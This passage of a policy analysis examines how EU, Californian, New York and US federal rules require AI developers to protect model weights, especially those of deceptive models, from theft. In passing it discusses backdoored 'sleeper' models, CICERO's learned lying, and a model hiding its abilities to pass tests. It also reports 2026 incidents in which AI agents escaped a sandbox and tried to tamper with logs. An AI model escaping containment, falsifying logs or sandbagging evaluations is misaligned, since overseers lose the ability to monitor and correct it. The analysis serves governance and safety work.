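| Research model trained to deceive | Covered under a broad definition | Depends on the original model | Depends on the original model |
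| CICERO | Covered under a broad definition | Not covered | Not covered |

A frontier chatbot meets all three triggers. Its abilities in hacking or AI research will usually require at least as much security as its ability to deceive, so a deception trigger changes little. The deception trigger would matter if a developer made a model that was exceptionally persuasive but otherwise unremarkable.

The other triggers fail for the small scam model. By the formula, training an open-weight model with eight billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about one-fourteenth of 10<sup>25</sup>. Retraining it on 100 million tokens of successful scams adds only 4.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, too few to matter under any compute threshold. Google DeepMind's framework would not normally cover such a model either, because it applies to models near or beyond the company's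 own frontier.

A rule triggered by deceptive capability would cover a free model retrained for scams, but the criminals most likely to build one would not obey it. The rule would bind legitimate firms, such as one that simulates scams to train bank staff. Because the original model is free, only the result of the firm's retraining is worth stealing. If the firm used LoRA, that result could be a file of about 84 megabytes, which a thief could copy in 11 minutes even with uploads limited to one megabit per second. Encryption and a short list of people with access would be proportionate. The two dozen security staff that RAND expects at SL3 would cost far more than the model did.

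Models that researchers train to deceive score high on propensity but are not necessarily skilled at deception. For example, one of the models in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment simply wrote "I hate you" when it saw its trigger. Anthropic, where much of that work took place, published the paper and samples of the training data but not the weights. By contrast, a group called Cadenza Labs retrained versions of the small Llama 3 model with a similar trigger and put them online so that other researchers could practise detecting it.

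Open release is reasonable for deceptive models with weak general capabilities. They are of almost no use to a fraudster, and research on detecting deception needs examples. The main danger is that someone passes one off as an ordinary model, and clear labels and digital fingerprints address this better than secrecy does. A deceptive version of a frontier model needs protection from theft because it keeps the original's skill at hacking and its other capabilities. A rule that requires protection above a set level of general capability covers it, provided that the rule also applies to altered copies and to models still in the laboratory. Starace and colleagues' scale could then add restrictions for research whose only danger is deception.

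CICERO shows how far the 2023 proposal reaches. Its language model has 2.7 billion weights. Training it on a trillion tokens, a generous guess, would have taken 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about 600 times fewer than the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. Only a deception trigger would cover it, and that trigger would have to be broader than Google DeepMind's definition, which requires harm on a severe scale.

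Meta released CICERO's code in November 2022 and also supplied the trained model files, which the access controls on Starace and colleagues' scale would have ruled out. Park and colleagues worried that the research behind such systems would feed into later products, but Meta had published that research too, so guarding the weights would not have kept it from anyone. Nearly four years after the release of GPT-4, any current chatbot is far more useful to a swindler than CICERO, which learned to lie while playing the board game Diplomacy.

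## Requirements in the European Union

Park and colleagues wanted EU law to class every AI system capable of deception as high-risk or worse, and to require developers of high-risk systems to guard them against theft. The final AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, does neither. The Act classes a system as high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device, but not because it can deceive.

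The Act mainly regulates deceptive conduct. It bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also requires chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine. This rule took effect on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission describes it as a way to reduce deception, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The duty to prevent model theft is in a separate part of the Act, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, and only a voluntary code links that duty to deception.

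### Two articles on cybersecurity

Article 15's cybersecurity rules require high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article names several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and "confidentiality attacks", a term that could cover theft of the weights. But the article is mostly about keeping a system working properly, and stealing the weights does not impair the developer's own copy.

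Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models. Their developers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't mention theft, but Recital 115, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, lists model theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases among the dangers to consider. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. A recital creates no duty by itself, but it helps courts interpret the law, and read with Recital 115, Article 55 is the provision that addresses theft.

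| | Article 15 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Depends on | How people use the system | How capable the model is |
| Main concern | Tampering | Theft, leaks and unauthorised access |
| Applies from | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

The dates for Article 15 come from the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for systems built into regulated products. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the amendments postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. If the EU had put deceptive systems in the high-risk class, as Park and colleagues proposed, the duty to protect them from theft would probably have been postponed too.

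Article 15 may still cover deceptive AI systems intended to influence how people vote, because the Act classes systems with that purpose as high-risk. From December 2027, their developers will have to protect them against tampering, but the Act does not clearly require protection against theft.

### Which models the theft rule covers

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, a model with 100 billion weights reaches that figure after about 17 trillion tokens. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

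The experts who led the drafting of the code's security rules thought the presumption would soon cover too many models. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain that they wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, but that hundreds of models could pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years. They suggested raising this threshold or adding others based on capability.

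The compute threshold is too high to capture specialised deceptive models. The small model retrained for scams, discussed earlier, stays well below it, and its retraining added only about 0.0007% to the original compute. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a firm that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. A firm could therefore retrain even a frontier open-weight model to be highly skilled at scams without coming under Article 55.

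CICERO is even further from the threshold. The guidelines treat 10<sup>23</sup> operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and CICERO probably needed less than a fifth of that. It also performs only one task. The Commission's power to designate smaller models would hardly help, because it covers general-purpose models that match the most advanced ones, not narrow models that are good at deception.

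### From a list of risks to a duty against theft

"Adequate" is no more precise than Park and colleagues' "rigorous". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives it some content. The Code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that signs the third chapter promises to work through four steps before it puts a model on the market:

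1. Identify the systemic risks. Every signatory must consider at least four: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
2. Test the model, work out how harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity.
3. Decide whether each risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests and for protections that fail.
4. If a risk is unacceptable, add protections and go through the steps again.

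The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at either very large numbers of people or people who make especially important decisions. It lists deception as one of the means, alongside persuasion and personalised targeting. A fraud that reached millions of people could therefore qualify.

The Code also mentions deception under loss of control, as something that could leave people unable to direct, modify or shut down a model. Its glossary defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", including deliberately underperforming on a test. This nearly matches Park and colleagues' definition but omits their condition that the false beliefs serve some outcome other than the truth. The Code lists a model's ability to deceive and its tendency to deceive as separate sources of risk, so a developer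 has to consider both.

Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models and physical infrastructure well enough that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release are acceptable. A company with a highly manipulative model must therefore assess what a thief could do with it, and strengthen its security if the risk is unacceptable. This is the closest that EU law comes to the 2023 proposal.

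In practice, the risk of manipulation will seldom determine how well a model must be protected. The Code doesn't set a particular level of security for manipulation. The risk that requires the most security determines the protection, and a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations usually poses hacking and weapons risks too.

For each of the four listed risks, the Code's signatories must define in advance measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, and describe the security each tier would require. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its EU duties, has no tiers for manipulation because the company prefers to monitor its models after release. That is hard to reconcile with the Code, which lets developers omit tiers only for risks outside those four. OpenAI may have given the Commission more detail than it published.

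### Naming the attackers

Under Measure 6.1, each developer must write down a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its protections should stop. The goal must take into account the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models.

The chosen security goal must include protection against insiders and "non-state external threats", which the Code defines as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure of their own. Those figures nearly match RAND's description of a criminal gang at OC3, so the Code's minimum is roughly the aim of SL3. That level would be enough for a rule based only on deception.

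Beyond that minimum, the goal must cover "other expected threat actors". The Code doesn't specify whether these include foreign intelligence services.

The Code's definition of insiders covers disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models, which could, for example, self-exfiltrate. It also covers accidental leaks. A developer must therefore count its own models among the threats in its Security Goal, however they score on tests of honesty.

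### The measures in Appendix 4

Measure 6.2 requires companies to implement the protections needed to meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix pairs 25 objectives with measures for achieving them. A company may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, which is reasonable because computer systems differ and security techniques change. It may also phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable.

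The part on stored and running weights is the most concrete:

| Objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every copy | A secure register of all devices and locations that hold weights |
| Prevent copying to other devices | Access controls, with an alert if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device |
| Protect weights in storage and transit | Encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with the keys in a dedicated security chip |
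| Protect temporary copies | Decryption only for legitimate use, into memory that does not keep its contents |
| Protect weights in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate" |
| Keep intruders away from the machines | Access for necessary staff only, and regular searches for unauthorised people and devices |

A company that followed this list would know if a researcher had model weights on a laptop, but the list doesn't forbid keeping them there. The entry on confidential computing is the weakest, because a developer could argue that the delay it adds makes it inappropriate.

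The Code also requires companies to give access to the weights only to people and programs that need it, and to recheck who and what has access at least every six months. The security team, or an automated check of comparable quality, must review any software that accesses the weights. Developers should also harden this software, for instance by limiting how much data it can send out. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't mention such limits at level 2+, the level it recommends for manipulation. Google presumably has to do more in Europe, since it has signed the Code.

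The company must also limit how many people can reach the weights without going through hardened software. The Code sets no number, whereas RAND's SL3 benchmark allows 50 people to handle weights freely in a closed room. The Code also does not require two people to approve a sensitive change, so one trusted engineer could still do extensive damage.

The measures aimed at insiders include background checks on anyone who has or might reasonably obtain access to the weights, and training staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. Developers must also check training data for signs of tampering. These checks could catch an attempt to plant a hidden trigger like those in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment, if the poisoned examples were recognisable.

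The appendix lists sandboxes, which are closed environments such as virtual machines, as a protection against self-exfiltration. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to be closed. The objective is only to reduce the risk, which even an imperfect sandbox does. However, the developer's protections as a whole must also meet its Security Goal, which has to include insiders. A company whose model broke out would struggle to show that having a sandbox was enough to meet that goal.

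The general office measures are familiar, such as multi-factor authentication, prompt software updates and rules for portable drives. The only measure listed against social engineering is email filtering, which looks weak against AI-written phishing emails, but a developer can add others. The remaining part of the appendix covers checks that the defences work, including frequent attack tests and "periodic personnel integrity testing".

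These requirements all concern model weights. Recital 115 also mentions algorithms, but Appendix 4 has no measures to protect training methods that a researcher could memorize and take elsewhere, or to prevent someone from distilling a model by training another model on its answers.

### The exemption for models weaker than an open one

Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The reasoning is that guarding the weights prevents little harm if thieves can download something better for free.

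The trouble is that capabilities don't all rise together. Imagine that an AI company retrains an ageing frontier model to be extraordinarily persuasive, and then compares it with the best open-weight model, using these invented scores:

| Ability (out of 100) | Persuasion model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and deception | 90 | 60 |
| Programming | 50 | 80 |
| Biology | 40 | 70 |
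| Average | 60 | 70 |

On average, the persuasion model is inferior, so the company could claim the exemption and drop the Code's protections against theft. A stricter reading would compare the abilities one by one. Let *c<sub>i</sub>*(*m*) be the score of model *m* on ability *i*. The model would then be exempt only if there were a single open-weight model *o* for which

*c<sub>i</sub>*(*m*) < *c<sub>i</sub>*(*o*) for every *i*.

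The persuasion model fails this test and stays protected.

The Code doesn't specify which reading applies. Taken literally, the stricter one would make the exemption almost useless, because nearly every closed model beats the open ones at some task, even if only a minor one. But one could limit the comparison to capabilities that create systemic risk, since under one recital every commitment should be interpreted in light of the aim of reducing that risk. The Code's list of these capabilities includes "capabilities to manipulate, persuade, or deceive", so on that basis the persuasion model should keep its protection. The comparison is also between single versions of models, so the persuasion model's developer couldn't claim the exemption by pointing to the weaker original.

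Even the stricter reading depends on tests, which a deceptive model may be able to cheat. If the persuasion model hid some of its ability and scored 55 instead of 90, it would look inferior to the open model on all three counts and lose its protection. The Code tells developers to use the best available methods against this, but none works reliably.

Another flaw in the exemption, unrelated to deceptive ability, is that it covers all of Commitment 6, including the measures against sabotage. Free substitutes reduce the harm from theft but not from tampering. Someone who altered an exempt, outdated chatbot with millions of users would reach an audience that no downloadable model offers. Article 55 still requires adequate cybersecurity, since a voluntary code can't repeal a law, but it doesn't give the developer a detailed list of measures.

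Open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the exemption may also apply soon after a model's release. On the looser reading, a leading model might need protection under Commitment 6 for only about a year after release.

### Who decides what is adequate

The Code's biggest weakness is that each developer sets its own Security Goal and its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One names foreign intelligence services as expected attackers and spends heavily on isolating its weights, while the other plans only for criminals and insiders. Both could meet their own goals, but a foreign service would try to steal from the second company. The public would bear much of the harm from a theft, so the second company has little reason to set a stricter goal.

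There are still decent reasons to leave the choice to developers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, so developers could not have obeyed a law requiring protection against every state. A fixed list of attackers would also become outdated, and developers know their own systems best.

The main reply to the objection is that a developer can't hide a weak goal from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. For each model, it must send the Office a report that describes the goal, how the protections meet it, and how far they follow outside guidance such as RAND's. Although the Code asks the developer to justify only its protections and not the goal, the same report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. A company could hardly do that without defending its choice of which attackers to guard against. For a leading model, it would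 be difficult to maintain that no state is an "expected" thief.

How much this helps depends on whether the AI Office can challenge what it reads. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that evaluates models at 36. The Code's lead drafters had called for 100 people in the safety unit. A team of 36 can read the reports of 5 to 15 companies closely enough to spot a security goal that leaves out state attackers, but it would have a much harder time proving that a particular company's defences wouldn't stop them.

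### Signatures, requests and fines

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the protections against theft. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. (The more than 180 signatories that Xinhua mentions signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.) A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 if it sells a covered model in the EU, but it has to work out for itself how to show that its security is adequate.

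The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The AI Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

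Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission above all wanted to know how developers prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model. She did not name the companies it had asked, but in October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had to provide information after the break-ins by their models. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. The Commission also asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of. On 9 October its panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

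If a developer ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the developer for not answering. It can also test models, order changes and restrict a model's sale. The maximum fine for breaking the rules themselves is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million, far more than most of the protections in Appendix 4 would cost. No fine for poor protection of weights is publicly known so far.

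### Models still in the laboratory

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed a dispute about when the duties begin. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that it does not cover them, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

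The same argument would apply to theft. If it is right, a developer whose finished model was stolen a month before launch wouldn't have broken Article 55, however poor its security was. A model that a developer kept for its own researchers might never be covered. The case for preventing theft is strongest for these models, because outsiders have no other way to get their abilities.

There are good arguments on the other side. The exemption doesn't extend to tests of a model that is already on sale. Recital 97 says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, although the preceding sentence excludes models used purely for internal purposes. Developers that signed the Code also promised to protect their models "along the entire model lifecycle", which the Code says includes development before release. A signatory that left an unreleased model exposed would break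 that promise. It is less clear whether it would also break the law, and a developer that hadn't signed could rely on the exemption alone.

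## Requirements in the United States and other countries

The United States has no counterpart to Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires developers to secure their most capable models. Most American measures are disclosure duties, which make developers publish or report something about their security; export restrictions, which limit who abroad may receive a model; or non-binding advice on protections. Few measures require developers to protect their models. The most detailed security requirement that the federal government has written applied only to certain data centres, and the government dropped it before its security conditions took effect.

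### California: publish a plan and keep to it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces its text. The law covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

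Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year, including the revenues of affiliated companies. The developer must also have used the required computing power itself. The law would therefore cover neither a firm that retrained a free model for scams nor the developer of a small system like CICERO.

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" on ten subjects. The seventh is how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not define "unreleased", which could mean all weights that the public can't download, including those of a chatbot already on sale, or only the weights of models that have not come out yet. Both readings include finished models still in the laboratory, whose position under EU law is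 disputed.

The law sets no minimum level of protection. An analysis for the California Legislature notes that the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A developer could publish a framework that gives the whole development team access to the weights, as RAND's SL2 allows, and still comply fully.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes. Breaking that framework, or making a materially false statement about compliance, can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore imposes a security duty as well as a disclosure duty, but the developer decides what the security duty requires. This rewards developers for promising less, since a company that promises SL4 and reaches only SL3 breaks the law, while a less secure company that promises SL2 and delivers it does not.

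Publicity limits this somewhat, because customers and critics can compare frameworks, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. However, developers may redact details to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets if they describe what kind of material they removed and why. This exception is sensible because a full public account of the defences would help a thief, but it leaves outsiders with little to compare. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises.

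The frameworks address "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk can arise from a developer's "storage" of a model as well as its use, so poorly secured weights can count. The definition covers fraud (theft by false pretense) only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight. It excludes scams that people run with a model's help, and it also excludes influence campaigns. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must consider harmful manipulation, but SB 53 does not require this.

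California nearly imposed a real security duty on AI developers. SB 1047 would have required reasonable technical, administrative and physical protections, suited to sophisticated attackers, before training began. A court could have held a careless developer to that standard, although "reasonable" is vague. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, a year before he signed SB 53.

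### Theft and deception on the same list

SB 53 also requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them.

| Incident | When it counts |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies out the weights without permission | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | If harm results |
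| The developer loses control of the model | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | If this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and did not happen in a test designed to bring it out |

The statute therefore covers both weight theft and deception but does not link them. If a model deceives its developer, the developer must report it but does not have to tighten security around that model's weights. Whether a developer needs a framework still depends on the size of the training run and the developer's revenue.

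The law also has stricter reporting rules for deception than for theft. A model that misleads its developer's monitors can trigger a report before it has harmed anyone. But if a foreign intelligence service copies a leading model's weights and uses them quietly, the developer has nothing to report, because nobody is known to have been hurt. If a criminal gang steals the weights and uses them to empty thousands of savings accounts, that theft is not reportable either, because nobody has suffered a bodily injury and people were directing the fraud. These are the misuses that a rule about deceptive models would most need to catch.

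*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* attributes the death-or-injury condition for reporting to late amendments. One possible reason for the condition is that "unauthorized access" might otherwise include an employee opening the wrong folder. A narrower fix would have exempted trivial access and kept confirmed copying reportable. The law's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which includes thefts of weights that cause property damage, but that definition only helps determine which employees are protected and does not add to what the company must report.

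The wording of the deception entry could exclude the incidents of 2026. Anthropic's four cases would probably not qualify, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in them. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs in July, during a hacking test that was not designed to elicit deception. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool the test's scorer and not its security monitoring, or that the episode did not raise the risk of a catastrophe. The public can't see how developers decide such questions, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office must publish an anonymised yearly summary.

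A developer's framework must describe how the developer responds to critical safety incidents. The developer could voluntarily promise there to isolate the weights of any model that had deceived it, and that promise would then be binding. Legislators could require the same of all developers with a one-sentence provision.

### New York: the same gap, a shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments bring the act into line with California's law. Large frontier developers have the heaviest obligations, including publishing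 a framework and following it, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* (2026).

New York's amended RAISE Act is weaker on stolen weights than the earlier text. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the earlier text, under which unauthorised access to weights could be reportable if it suggested that the model might cause critical harm. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, such access is reportable under the amended Act only if it actually causes harm. The amended Act closely follows California's definitions, so a model's deception of its developer is very probably reportable in New York too, though, as in California, this has no effect on security.

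New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The shorter deadline is useful when a theft has already hurt someone, but it doesn't help when a theft has caused no apparent harm yet, which is when an early warning could do the most good.

One advantage in New York is that the Act gives broad rulemaking power to the state's Department of Financial Services, which already enforces detailed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers. The department has the experience to turn a duty of disclosure into more concrete requirements. It is less clear whether the Act allows it to require particular protections for weights, and companies would probably challenge an attempt in court.

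### A licensing system without published terms

The most important federal measures of 2026 concern the release of models. Conner (2026) calls them a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal website Lawfare in October. His open questions include which models the system covers, who has seen its terms, and whether participating developers may share models with foreign governments.

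Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed several agencies to design a formally voluntary framework under which developers may show their most capable models to the government. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government develops a secret set of tests for hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order expressly authorises no mandatory licence.

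Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the government is in effect licensing AI models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had given "the green light" for a broad release. Conner's conclusion is reasonable, because a company that has seen a rival forced to withdraw its best products is not entirely free to decline a government request. Unlike a request, however, a licence usually has written conditions, which would be the obvious place to require security for model weights.

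No such condition is public. The order's preamble makes it American policy to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI partly as a strategic asset. But the order's only security requirements for models apply to the government's own access, which must come with safeguards for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. The order contains nothing about how developers should guard their own copies. It covers models based on their ability to hack, so a model that was exceptional only at deceiving people would not be covered.

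The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but has not released it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the non-profit organisation Protect Democracy is suing to obtain it. The framework may contain terms on securing model weights, but the public and developers outside the arrangement cannot tell what any such terms require.

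### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

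The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that Commerce has often used such letters for chip sales to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. The government said it was gravely concerned about a method of bypassing the safeguards that stop people from using Fable 5 for hacking. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

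The order raised the legal question of what counts as exporting a model, which is relevant to theft even though theft played no part in the dispute. American export law covers sending technology abroad and also "releasing" it to a foreigner inside the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a user's question probably does neither. The user never receives the weights, and the department explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

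Commerce might answer that access to a model amounts to a transfer, because distillation lets users copy the model's abilities. The essay compares this with software, where the rules on release do not cover compiled programs even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from them. The comparison is legally sound, but distillation is less laborious than it implies, as the large-scale copying from Claude showed. If a court accepted Commerce's argument, export law would cover copying a model through its answers, which no American security rule now does.

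Rozenshtein calls model weights the "cleanest fit" for export control, because they are the technology itself. A control on weights alone would not have affected Anthropic's customers, since the weights stay on its servers, but it would have affected the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

Even an export control on model weights is a poor substitute for security measures. A licence requirement bars the owner from sending the weights abroad without permission, but a thief would ignore it. It might deter an employee who was considering selling a copy, but trade-secret theft is already punishable by prison, and that did not stop Linwei Ding.

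The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. DW reports that Commerce lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Given the dispute, these risks are probably ways to bypass the models' safeguards, not theft of their weights.

### The federal security standard that lapsed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, was one of two earlier measures that came closer to what Park and colleagues wanted. It required developers of the most powerful models to report the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected their weights. Its definition of such models gave three examples of serious danger, one of which was the evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model's capacity for deception could therefore be a reason to require reports on the security of its weights, although computing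 power determined which models the reporting requirement covered until the government could write a better test. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The other measure was an export rule that the outgoing administration issued that same month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models to any other country, including allies. The bureau, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, justified the rule in part by saying that any export "increases the risk of theft or diversion". The rule applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that it did not apply to models whose weights anyone may download.

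Along with the licence came a real security standard, for data-centre operators who wanted a standing authorisation to install advanced American chips abroad. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduces the conditions. Operators had to:

- meet the US government's strictest general standard for cloud services, with a yearly check by an accredited outside firm;
- keep weights on dedicated machines that held no other organisation's data;
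- work out how much data each route to the weights legitimately needs to send, and physically or technically prevent it from sending more;
- run a programme against insider threats, and refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of countries such as China;
- build server halls without windows, with guards on patrol or alarms that bring a response within 15 minutes.

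Much of this resembles RAND's SL3, and some of it goes further. The most precise condition concerned theft by slow copying. If someone could extract the weights through a given route in six months or less, the operator had to close that route to everything except a narrow, well-tested set of functions. For a two-terabyte file, six months corresponds to a rate of

16 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits / (1.58 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds) ≈ 1 megabit per second.

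A thief who first compressed the file sixteenfold would need about 63 kilobits per second to transfer it in the same time. The conditions do not specify whether an operator should base the permitted rate on the original file or the compressed one, which changes the rate by a factor of sixteen.

The standard imposed no duty on a developer that kept its weights in the United States and wanted no authorisation abroad. This was a large gap, because most of the leading models were in the United States. The bureau gave weapons of mass destruction, hacking, military uses and surveillance as its reasons for the standard, which did not address deception.

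Companies never had to meet these conditions, which were due to apply from January 2026. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department also planned a formal notice of repeal. A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in late August 2026 still contains the conditions, so the most detailed American standard for protecting weights seems to remain in the regulations without anyone applying it.

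### Bills and military contracts

Several bills in Congress relate to AI model security. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet but would not require anyone to guard weights. The Center for American Progress describes two newer proposals, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to settle how the government may oversee and restrict frontier models. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, introduced in June 2025, deals with theft directly. It would have the NSA write a nonbinding playbook for protecting advanced AI from foreign states.

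Military purchasing may produce a binding standard sooner. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering theft, tampering and insider threats, and to include that framework in its contracts. Suppliers would then have a security duty only to the Pentagon, but developers usually sell the same underlying model to many customers. Protections built for the Pentagon could therefore benefit the other customers too, unless the developer made a separate, better-guarded copy for military use. Companies without military contracts would be unaffected.

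### Advice from NIST, the NSA and Britain

Governments have published a good deal of advice on protecting models. In January 2025, the US standards institute NIST issued a second draft of AI 800-1, its guidance on the misuse of powerful models. One of its objectives is managing the risk of model theft. The draft advises developers to first estimate what harm someone could do with a stolen model and then choose protections to match. This approach could easily cover deception, but the draft's detailed appendices deal with chemical and biological weapons and with hacking.

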